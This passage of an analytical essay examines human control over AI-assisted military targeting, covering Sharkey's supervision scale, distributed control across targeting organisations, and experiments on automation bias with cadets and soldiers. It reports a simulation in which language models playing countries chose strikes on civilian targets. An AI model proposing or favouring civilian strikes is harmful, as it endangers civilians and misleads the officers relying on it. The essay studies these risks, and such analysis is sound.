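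Outsiders can rarely tell how much thought went into an approval. Marijan mentions a student named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, who was 20 when an American strike in Iraq killed him in 2024. An investigation by The Independent and Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials had acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. The evidence that approvals often involve little thought therefore comes mainly from experiments on automation bias and from reports of very short reviews in Gaza.

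### Sharkey's five levels

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, offered a scale for sorting good supervision from bad. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), written for governments discussing autonomous weapons at the UN, adapts the scale from research on how people supervise machines. He had discussed that research at more length in *Staying in the loop* (2016).

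| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
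| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Sharkey bases his verdicts on the psychology of fast and slow thinking. When people think fast and automatically, they suppress doubt, accept suggestions, ignore missing evidence and build a story from fragments. They might mistake people loading muck rakes onto a truck for people loading rifles. Slow thinking can correct these errors, but it needs attention, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it.

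Choosing from a machine-made list is level 2 in Sharkey's classification of human control over weapons. Sharkey calls ranked lists "particularly problematic" because people tend to accept the top entry unless they have the time and attention to think. This concern applies to Maven, whose users can rank targets by strategic importance.

A list can also move from level 2 to level 3 without any change to the software. If a commander has ten targets and enough aircraft for three, someone must compare the targets, which brings out reasons for choosing some over others. If there are enough aircraft for all ten, nobody has to choose, and the operator just approves or declines each entry in turn, which is the level 3 arrangement that Sharkey rejects.

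The scale has two weaknesses as a test of filtering. It describes only the last step, so an officer at level 1 may deliberate carefully about a target she knows of only because a filter showed it to her. Level 1 is also very hard to reach, since it requires "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. The ground commander in Uruzgan lacked that awareness even though he was relying on people rather than algorithms.

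Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) keep a slightly modified version of the scale but drop the single minimum for all cases. They propose "if-then" rules, in which the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task determine how much human control the law should require. Such rules could require more human control for a strike in a city than for defending a ship against incoming missiles.

### Meaningful human deliberation

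Most definitions of meaningful human control were written for weapons. Tests such as whether a person can abort an attack are of little use for judging whether a staff officer reading three proposed plans has control. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, therefore introduced "meaningful human deliberation" as a precondition for control. It means that the operator can critically assess and compare a system's proposed courses of action under uncertainty, with enough time and awareness of the system's limits to reach a considered judgement instead of passively accepting a proposal.

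Drinkall expects language models to make this harder. They produce fluent justifications for whatever they recommend, and a well-written one can make an officer less inclined to look for faults in the plan. Faster decision cycles also leave less time to look for them.

Drinkall's own experiment shows why the definition should include awareness of the system's limits. Three language models played countries in 90 simulated crises. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Much newer models have since replaced both, and the experiment didn't directly test deliberation because no human operators took part. But an officer working from Llama's proposals would have started with more dangerous options than one working from Gemini's, and neither could have learned this by studying one set of plans closely. Drinkall wants militaries to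 test models for such tendencies and tell operators the results.

The definition still leaves a gap, because it covers assessing and comparing the listed plans but not adding one that the software left out, such as waiting.

### Losing the habit of judgement

Some critics would object to heavy reliance on filters even if every recommendation were correct, because people can lose the ability to make moral judgements through lack of practice. Schwarz suggests that armed forces may cause this loss, called moral deskilling, by using technology to reduce morally risky decisions. Dorsey (2026), in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting*, argues that over-reliance on computer models may displace the context-dependent judgements involved in weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

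Ringquist and Thompson, two instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, give the fullest version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026). They start from Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and decide well. Aristotle thought that people acquire it by practice, as they become brave by acting bravely. A commander who accepts recommendations day after day is likewise training herself to defer, even if the recommendations are better than her own ideas would have been.

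Ringquist and Thompson do not oppose military AI. They think a commander who routinely ignored useful tools would lack prudence, and they want officers to learn to plan both with and without AI.

Nobody in this debate has measured the loss of skill. Ringquist and Thompson discuss Israel's use of AI in Gaza but expressly leave aside whether it deskilled the officers involved. Deskilling is plausible because most skills fade without use, but a decline in moral judgement would be hard to detect because there is no agreed way to score it. An army could at least have the same officers plan without software every year, then ask experienced judges to compare the plans without knowing which year each came from.

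AI could also help officers make moral judgments. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl points to research on systems that help people notice and manage their emotions when they make hard decisions. Software that takes over tedious work could also leave officers more time for moral questions. Commanders can still deliberate slowly after a fast search, so Schwarz goes too far in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) when she calls AI's emphasis on speed "utterly incompatible with ethical deliberation". Her objection is stronger where commanders want the decision itself to be fast.

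### Human staffs also filter

The best reply to the critics builds on Ringquist and Thompson's claim that AI can act as a "trusted staff officer". Generals have never read every report. Their staffs decide which reports matter, condense them into a briefing and propose a few courses of action. If relying on someone else's selection rules out control, no commander of a large force has ever had control.

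This refutes the simple version of the argument. For the argument to hold, critics have to show that a staff officer provides something that software does not.

One possible difference between a human staff and software is that a commander can ask an officer what she left out and why, and keep asking. An image detector gives only a label and a score. A language model will reply at length, but its explanation may be plausible and still have little to do with how it reached its output. People also invent reasons afterwards. Software can have an advantage because it can store every object it rejected. If the designers allow it, an officer can call up the fifty objects just below the cut-off, which no human staff could list from memory.

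Military colleagues also share context that software lacks. Schwarz notes that an operator who receives an order from a human commander probably knows something of that person's training, preferences and biases, and so has some idea when to object. The same is true of a commander listening to her staff. A good staff officer will also mention a school next to the target without being asked. Software changes more abruptly than colleagues do, and Schwarz warns that frequent updates can stop operators from forming a reliable picture of how a system behaves. But people who share a background can also make the same mistake, as the drone crew in Uruzgan did when they all read the convoy as hostile. And in a very large headquarters, the commander doesn't know most of the staff.

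The critics seldom mention that a large staff benefits from its members making different mistakes. If one analyst in twenty takes every truck under a tarpaulin for a farm vehicle, the staff will miss roughly a twentieth of the launchers hidden this way. A single model that makes the same mistake will miss all of them in every district where the army uses it.

Officers were reprimanded after Uruzgan, but nobody can reprimand a model, so Ringquist and Thompson conclude that the commander must make the decision and answer for it. The prospect of punishment gives a staff officer a motive to be careful, though it did not prevent the deaths in Uruzgan. An army could create a similar motive when it uses software by recording who set each threshold and who accepted the test results, and holding those people responsible.

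On balance, the comparison supports a narrower claim than the critics' original one. Commanders who rely on a filter can still have control if they can question it, know how it tends to fail and can find a person who is responsible for it. Armies built these conditions into human staffs over a long time, but they have to build them into software deliberately.

### When a sample is enough

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees with the critics that putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security. But she denies that armed forces ever required direct human control of their tools. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot is still responsible, despite not steering. Kahn relies on testing, training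 and clear rules of responsibility to make such delegation safe.

A commander could check a random sample of a target list instead of every entry. Ringquist and Thompson repeat a figure attributed to Israeli intelligence officers, an error rate of about 10 percent in a process that produced a list of some 37,000 people in Gaza. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A careful check of 400 randomly chosen names would probably find around 40 errors, and the commander could then be 95 percent confident that the true rate lay between roughly 7 and 13 percent. That is a good basis for deciding whether to use the list, but the check would identify only those 40 people and leave about 3,660 others on the list, still unidentified.

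Sampling works well when a single error does little damage or someone can correct it later. A quartermaster can accept a shipment of shells after inspecting a few crates. In targeting, a sample can show that a system is fit for use, but not that the next strike is justified. The catapult comparison fails for a similar reason, because everyone on deck sees at once whether a launch worked, while an army may never learn who was in a truck it struck.

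Even to test the system by sampling, the checkers need information that did not come from the system, and they have to sample again when conditions change, for example when the army moves the detector to a quieter district. They also have to examine what the software rejected, which takes a far larger sample. Among the 9,614 objects without a box in the earlier example, ten were real targets. A random check of 400 would miss all ten about two times in three, and the checkers could conclude that the filter had missed nothing. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, they would need to examine about 2,500 objects.

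An operator working through a queue of targets cannot organise independent checks alone. Someone else has to draw the sample and pay for the checks, and someone needs the authority to stop using the system if the results are bad.

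## The case that control lies in the whole targeting organisation

If other people have to test the software, draw the samples and decide when to stop using it, they already have part of the control over a strike. Some scholars think control has always been shared in this way, and that no single operator ever understood a whole strike. In their view, the people who share control include those who maintain target databases, set thresholds, test software, approve plans and write the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. These scholars can accept that approving a filtered list gives one operator little control, because they ask whether the armed force as a whole has it.

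### A pilot who never sees the target

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar whose research the Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned, illustrates this with an ordinary bombing mission in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post for the International Committee of the Red Cross. An F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot gets a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely civilian harm, the recommended weapons, the exact aim point and a weather forecast. The pilot then flies to within range, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot presses a switch, and GPS guides the bomb down.

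The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis. If the expected civilian harm is low, the pilot may not even need headquarters' final approval. By the critics' standard, this pilot has hardly any reasons of their own. Ekelhof thinks it is a mistake to look to the pilot for those reasons, because other people examined the compound beforehand. She calls this "distributed control".

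Her example shows that much routine bombing from crewed aircraft would fail a test applied only to the last person. A critic could accept that and conclude that routine bombing is badly controlled too, so the argument depends on how good the earlier checks are.

### How a target gets onto the list

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes those checks from NATO doctrine, targeting courses, war games and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. NATO's governing council first sets the political aims and approves broad categories of targets. Six phases follow, which often overlap:

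1. The commander turns the political aims into military objectives and limits.
2. Staff develop, check and rank possible targets.
3. Specialists match each target to a weapon or a non-lethal method and estimate the civilian harm.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns targets to units.
5. The units plan and carry out the attack.
6. Staff assess the results, which the commander uses to adjust the objectives.

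Staff do much of the work of choosing targets in the second phase, although the debate about autonomous weapons mostly concerns the fifth. They vet each target by checking that the intelligence is correct and that the target does what the analysts think it does. They also validate it by asking whether an attack would be lawful, whether it would serve the commander's objectives and what would happen if they left the target alone. The last question brings back the option of not striking. A working group then reviews the targets, and officers present them to a board that includes legal and political advisers, where the commander approves, rejects or suspends each one.

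A filter affects every later step in this chain. Ekelhof argued in 2018 that software that determines what data people see can be at least as influential as software that releases weapons. If the detector doesn't draw a box around the truck at the farm, the vetting staff, the lawyer and the board may never consider it.

An organisation can notice omissions in one way that a lone operator usually can't, because its analysts study how an enemy's forces fit together, including which units depend on which others. If they know that a missile brigade has twelve launchers and the filtered list shows six, someone can look for the other six.

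That analysis can take many months, and Ekelhof mainly describes targets that staff prepare in advance. In the Balkans, in Libya and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State, NATO countries found that they could easily run out of such targets within days or weeks. When a target appears suddenly, staff follow similar steps in much less time, and a pilot may not even know what kind of target it is. If a board spent ten minutes on each of the 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day of the Iran war, it would need to work nonstop for about a week. Staff could have reviewed many of those targets before the war, but not any that the software found that morning.

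Ekelhof also cites Center for Naval Analyses research on US drone operations in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the entire process, including planning and training, and not just on the aircraft. This supports her view that outsiders should examine the whole organisation, though the research was about drones, not algorithmic filters.

### Good data and clear judgements

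Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer who teaches at Georgia Tech, thinks that automation makes the organisation matter more. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as what is under the tarpaulin. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. As software makes predictions easier to make, an organisation needs more good data and clear judgements to use them.

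Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, sort military tasks on this basis:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement is easy to define in advance** | Automation works well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky and can cause targeting errors |
| **Judgement is difficult** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

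Target filters can easily fall in the top right box. "Find missile launchers" is a clear instruction, so the task looks ready for automation. But the developers may have had very few pictures of launchers under tarpaulins, and the software will produce a ranked list even so.

Lindsay also goes through eight conditions that favour machine learning, drawn from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include large sets of past cases with known answers, clear feedback and a task that doesn't change quickly. War rarely meets them, although he grants that commanders tolerate some error. Where military automation works, he thinks it is because people have made the task more regular with standard procedures, shared categories and well-kept data.

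This takes a lot of staff, who have to repair data feeds, decide what to predict and notice when the enemy changes its behaviour. Lindsay describes real systems as "loops within loops", so one person in "the loop" does only a small part of the human work. The computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from a panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme, pointed out that programmers often had to fix military software in the field. Some of their notes were on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Maven's developers did similar work when soldiers told them that the weather was affecting the algorithm. Steve Feldstein said on a Lawfare podcast that he expects only a small group of high-capacity militaries to have full systems like Maven for now.

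Parts of Lindsay's argument have dated. In 2023 he wrote that war "at machine speed" would always be ten years away. By March 2026, in The Conversation's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran*, he was crediting decades of investment and experience for the speed of the US attack. Language models can now compare plans and produce arguments about trade-offs, so it is harder to say that software can't do anything resembling judgement. His case is stronger if it rests on authority. Someone has to be entitled to decide how many civilian lives to risk for one launcher, and has to answer for that decision.

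In the same article, Lindsay says that Israel's lax rules of engagement probably mattered more for civilian deaths in Gaza than automation bias did. He doesn't measure either effect, but the distinction is important because an operator who checks every target perfectly against a permissive rule will still approve strikes that a stricter rule would forbid.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a philosophical version of this view in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Like Schwarz, they start from Fischer and Ravizza's idea that people control an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. But they let that process include machines and many people. They wrote about autonomous weapons, but their two conditions also apply to a filter.

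The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. While you are making coffee, it starts to rain and the BBC switches to last year's final. You come back, see Federer serving for the match and switch off, believing he will win this year's final. He does, so your belief is true, but it doesn't track the result, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost. In the same way, a system that reports no children at a target tracks the facts only if it would have reported children had they been there.

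The system also has to change its behaviour when the relevant people's reasons change. Those people can be designers, lawmakers or commanders, and need not include the operator. Tracking these people's reasons doesn't make an attack right. If a commander knowingly uses a system for an unlawful attack and it does what she wants, she is in control and therefore guilty.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

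We can test the earlier list of 386 boxes for tracking by changing one fact and asking whether the list would change too. If a tarpaulin covered the load, the software might treat the truck at the farm the same whether it carried grain or a launcher. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system is perfect and suggest a reasonable threshold for reliability. But an average is not enough, because a detector that finds 95 percent of all targets can still miss nearly every covered one.

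Next, suppose the commander's reasons change. The fighting has moved into a town, and the commander would now rather miss some launchers than hit civilians. If nobody raises the threshold, the list still reflects the priorities of whoever set it for open country.

The same list can fail the tracing test even when everyone means well. Say the engineer knows tarpaulins lower the score but assumes the commander will allow for this. The commander accepts responsibility for the strikes but thinks an empty patch on the map means an empty valley. Each meets only half of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this kind of gap between programmers and commanders, and recommend better training and clearer institutional roles.

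They use it to answer Roorda (2015), who argues in *NATO's Targeting Process* that states could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they followed steps like NATO's and people decided when and how to use the weapons. They agree with Roorda that nobody has to be present at the moment of attack, but doubt that existing procedures give commanders the understanding they need. Amoroso and Tamburrini likewise reject a Dutch approach that places human control at the planning stage, because they consider it too permissive.

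Tracing is also a weaker condition than it may seem. A test engineer who understood the detector perfectly and accepted her share of the blame would meet the definition even if she learned of the strike only afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing is meant to ensure that people can prevent bad outcomes, so the condition should explicitly include the time and authority to stop a strike or suspend the filter.

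### What the last operator needs to know

On this view, the last operator doesn't need to understand every step. Van den Hoven compares the operator to an airline pilot. Before a flight, the pilot has to make sure that the cockpit systems will let her do her duty, or have others inspect them for her. She can rely on engineers and mechanics, but the designers have to make it possible for her to ask the right questions.

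A military operator similarly needs to know who checked what, when and under which conditions, and what nobody checked. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot gets six kinds of information, but her list has no separate entry for who vetted the target or on what date. For the list that includes the farm, an army could divide the work like this:

| Who checks | What they check | What the last operator needs to know |
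|---|---|---|
| Database staff | Whether the record is still correct | Date and source of the last review |
| Test team | How often the detector fails, and in what conditions | For example, that nobody tested it on covered vehicles |
| Officer who sets the threshold | Whether the cut-off suits the mission | The cut-off and the reason for it |
| Legal adviser | Whether an attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement | The facts on which the advice depends |
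| Last operator | Whether anything has changed since the other checks | How to delay or stop the strike |

The operator can do her part only if she knows what the others relied on. If the lawyer approved the strike because the farmhouse was thought to be empty, a light in the window is a reason to stop. If the screen shows only "approved", she may see the light and not realise that it matters.

### When everyone relies on someone else

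Spreading control across the targeting organisation risks each person assuming that another has checked. Ekelhof recognises that sharing responsibility creates more chances to catch mistakes, but that new technology in the chain could also leave nobody accountable.

Suppose three reviewers each catch 80 percent of wrong entries. If they work independently, only 8 of 1,000 wrong entries get past all three. If the second and third simply trust the first, 200 get through. Reviewers may also look less carefully because they expect others to look later. If each catches only 40 percent, 216 get through even when they work independently, more than the 200 that one careful reviewer would miss. The school in Minab was on a target list even though staff were supposed to revalidate its records regularly.

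Shared software makes independent checks harder. If the analyst, the lawyer and the commander open the same page in Maven, they may all rely on the same wrongly merged symbol. Woodcock and Dorsey point out that such interfaces hide several layers of processing, making it hard to question where the data came from. They also warn that people defer more to output that carries institutional authority. A label marking a target as vetted could therefore make the last operator less careful.

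Defenders of distributed control can reply that armies should assign each check to a named person. A statement signed by a particular officer, such as "I compared this record with an image taken in the past seven days", leaves much less room for assumptions than "Staff reviewed this target". It also lets the operator see what the officer did not check.

Several groups are working on how to divide such duties. The AutoPractices toolkit covers nine stages, from before a system's development to its review or retirement. A NATO research group has identified 17 methods for keeping human control, including design guidelines, measures of situation awareness and organisational training, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide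 them. These are proposals, and none provides evidence that named duties reduce targeting errors.

Signatures can also become a formality, so somebody outside the chain has to audit the checks. In an exercise, auditors could add 100 entries with known errors to the list and count how many the staff approve. If three reviewers work independently and each catches 80 percent of the errors, about one entry should get through, compared with about 20 if two of them trust the first.

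The auditors would have to run this test at a wartime pace. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that armies should evaluate the model together with its data, interface, operators, command structure and tempo, because a model that does acceptably on a fixed benchmark may behave very differently when people process thousands of outputs under pressure. Auditors should also test for omissions, for example by parking a covered launcher where a drone will film it and checking whether anyone notices if the list omits it.

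An army also has to decide in advance who can act on a bad result. Suspending the filter during a war could leave a commander without most of the day's targets, so the decision should not belong only to someone whose superiors judge them by the number of strikes.

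## Do operators notice when a recommendation is wrong?

An audit with planted errors is in effect an experiment. Researchers have run smaller versions of it with civilians, cadets and soldiers, and the results seem to contradict each other. In one study, people usually abandoned their own judgement when a robot disagreed. In another, officer trainees made much the same decisions whether the software's labels were right, wrong or absent.

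Critics of filtered lists mostly expect automation bias. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that legal and ethical writers repeat this expectation so often that it may become conventional wisdom before anyone knows whether it is true. Research outside the military has also found algorithm aversion, especially when the stakes are high.

Commission errors and algorithm aversion need different tests. Researchers test for the first by giving people wrong advice and seeing whether they act on it. They test for the second by giving right advice to people who are mistaken and seeing whether they refuse it. An operator can pass the first test by refusing all advice and the second by accepting all of it, so a good score on one means little without the other. None of the experiments here measured omission errors, because they all showed participants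 the target.

### Friend or enemy?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, tried to tell their own side's military aircraft from an enemy's. They first practiced on five pictures, with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

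In about eight of every nine rounds, a teammate offered an opinion after the participant answered, and the participant could change the answer or keep it. In the other rounds, the participant got no advice and the first answer stood. The teammate was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described the teammate either as extensively tested and trained for this task or as still in testing, and they made its opinion right or wrong at random.

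People changed 23 percent of the answers on which they received advice. The advice was random, so it contradicted their first answer in only about half of those rounds. If people hardly ever changed an answer when the advice agreed with it, they changed nearly half of the answers that the advice contradicted.

Participants followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested algorithm, but they preferred the algorithm when the teammate was still in testing. Their knowledge of AI also made a difference. Those with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer on an algorithm's advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with some background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. The figure for the most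 knowledgeable group is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

These figures measure how much people relied on advice, not whether they relied on it too much. Someone who changed a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as someone who did the reverse. The participants were also bad at the task. In practice they got an average of 2.65 pictures out of five right, when random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who can do no better than guess has good reason to take advice from almost anyone. To learn about officers, researchers needed participants who could recognise the aircraft.

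### The same test at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against a guide.

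| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when it came | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and fourth rows differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9 percent is a share of all 516 rounds, including those in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. The advice was wrong in about half of the rounds, or roughly 258, and 20 errors in 258 rounds is 7.8 percent. The same calculation for the civilians gives 18 percent. Kahn and colleagues obtained 8.3 and 18.2 percent from a statistical model that used only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The percentages based only on rounds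 with wrong advice are the better measure of how often such advice misleads people.

Kahn and colleagues' measure of automation bias leaves out some of the wrong advice that goes unnoticed. A cadet who mistakes an enemy aircraft for a friendly one, and is then advised that it is friendly, has no reason to change the answer. This doesn't count as automation bias, because the cadet made the mistake before the advice came. During practice, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the test, they would have started with the same mistake as the algorithm in about 23 of every 100 rounds with wrong advice. Adding the 8 rounds in which the advice changed their minds, about 31 wrong recommendations in 100 would have got through. An army that wants to know how many false targets its officers will approve needs this total, because the 8 includes only the mistakes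 that the advice caused.

The 44 percent is harder to interpret. The cadets also got right advice in about 258 rounds, so 229 refusals would mean that they turned it down almost nine times in ten. That is too high for distrust to explain. Kahn and colleagues counted a refusal whenever people kept their first answer, so the count must include many who were already right. If the cadets were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, about 59 of the 258 first answers would have been wrong. Cadets changed 29 of them, or about half. The civilians probably started with more mistakes but changed about the same share of all their answers after right advice, so they would have corrected a smaller share of their mistakes.

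This weakens two of the paper's conclusions. Kahn and colleagues report that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, and that cadets were no less averse than civilians. Both comparisons depend on a count that mixes people who distrusted the algorithm with people who agreed with it. They warn that the measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

The finding on commission errors is firmer, although its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and lessons about AI make cadets more careful. The cadets were more sceptical of AI than the civilians. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while more civilians agreed than disagreed. But the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, and the civilians got only 52 percent right in practice. The gap in commission errors persisted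 after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five pictures measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may be too small. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common. They were volunteers, 236 of the 529 whom the course director had invited.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the teammate was described as "extensively" tested as when it was described as still in testing, although the advice was equally likely to be wrong in both cases. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-placed trust. That would be reasonable in ordinary life, where testing is usually evidence of reliability, but in the experiment the cadets were responding to an assurance that could mislead them.

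### Advice that people could not check

A cadet who doubted the advice could compare the wings and tail with a guide, but participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had only their memory. In the first of two experiments, 135 participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight pictures of places, each for about two-thirds of a second and each with a symbol marking either enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol had been on it.

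A humanlike robot then gave its opinion, either in the room or from a screen. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had said beforehand that it could make mistakes and had stressed that the decision was the participant's. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant half of the time, whatever the right answer was.

Participants changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases when the robot disagreed with them and kept it in 98.8 percent when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but in the rounds where the robot disagreed, only 53.8 percent of their final answers were right. The robot's physical presence made no difference. In the second experiment, which used on-screen robots that varied in how human they looked, participants changed their answers in 67.3 percent of disagreements, according to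 the Houston Herald.

The participants still used some judgment of their own. If their first answers were equally accurate in every kind of round, the published figures imply that they gave up about 53 percent of their right answers and about 72 percent of their wrong ones, so they must have had some sense of which answers were weak. They also reported more confidence in answers they kept against the robot's advice (an average of 66 out of 100) than in answers they changed (49).

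Changing an answer can also be reasonable. When two independent observers disagree about a yes-or-no question, it makes sense to follow the more accurate one. A participant who expected to be right 72 percent of the time and thought the robot was right 85 percent of the time should have changed every answer it contradicted. But participants were given no evidence of the robot's accuracy, not even whether its past answers were right, so they couldn't correct a wrong impression of it. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often. An operator may be in the same position with a new system if headquarters doesn't report which of the system's targets were real.

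By the same rough calculation, wrong advice led the robot's partners to give up a right answer in about 38 percent of all rounds with wrong advice. In the West Point study, the share was 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the civilians.

Holbrook and his colleagues wanted people to make a serious decision without knowing who was right, and showed them reminders that mistakes could kill children. They did not intend the task to resemble real target identification. The study is therefore good evidence of how people treat advice when their own evidence is poor, but weak evidence of how often drone crews are in that position.

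### Labels on a video

For the paper *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. The trainees watched film clips of about 20 seconds each and decided whether to shoot the person in each one. In one series of clips, actors carried a rifle or a camera; in the other, they carried a gun or a phone. The trainees controlled a crosshair with a mouse, as if operating a remote gun to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

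Each trainee watched 12 clips. Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels named the wrong object. Neither correct nor false labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw themselves. The briefing may have encouraged this by warning that labels could be wrong. The labels also only named objects, so the trainees still had to judge intent, whereas the algorithm in the aircraft test gave the whole answer.

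Trainees who trusted their own eyes did not always decide correctly. If the published coefficients come from a standard logit model, trainees in the first series made the right decision in the clearer clips about 93 percent of the time when the person held a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when it was a camera. Most of them would then have shot someone who was holding a camera. A correct label could have prevented many of those errors, but there is no sign that it did. In the second series, the same calculation gives about 95 percent correct decisions overall, so the labels could have improved accuracy only slightly.

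The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. For the clearer clips in the first series, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error was about 10 percentage points in either direction for a decision that was otherwise evenly balanced. An effect of that size would matter in a headquarters that handles hundreds of targets. The result still counts against the assumption that people automatically believe whatever a computer displays.

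### Approving a strike and spotting an error

The largest military study used a more realistic system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* outlines the basic comparison, in which participants in a simulated decision assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts.

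Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians and their property, though Shereshevsky does not say how large it was. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but adds that this is a single study with clear limits.

In the second experiment, the gap between human and AI sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information about the basis for a recommendation. A reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) describes this information as three pieces of source data for each strike. The study's abstract, which Schneier reprints, concludes that such features reduce aversion and lead people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

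However, an approval rate can't show whether operators notice errors. Suppose three officers each review 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| Officer | Right recommendations approved | Wrong recommendations approved | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| B | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| C | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76% |

Officer A approves 90 percent of recommendations and officer B approves half, whether the recommendations are right or wrong. B looks much more cautious, but neither officer can tell a right recommendation from a wrong one. Only officer C detects errors, and C's overall approval rate lies between the other two. If soldiers approve fewer strikes when the intelligence comes from AI, they may be detecting more errors, as C does, or only approving fewer strikes of both kinds, as B does.

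The same problem affects the explanation condition. An explanation that led officer B to decide as officer A does would remove B's reluctance and let through eight more wrong strikes. One that led B to decide as C does would make B approve more of the right targets and catch more of the wrong ones. Both would raise the approval rate. To tell them apart, researchers have to know which recommendations are wrong and count approvals of right and wrong recommendations separately.

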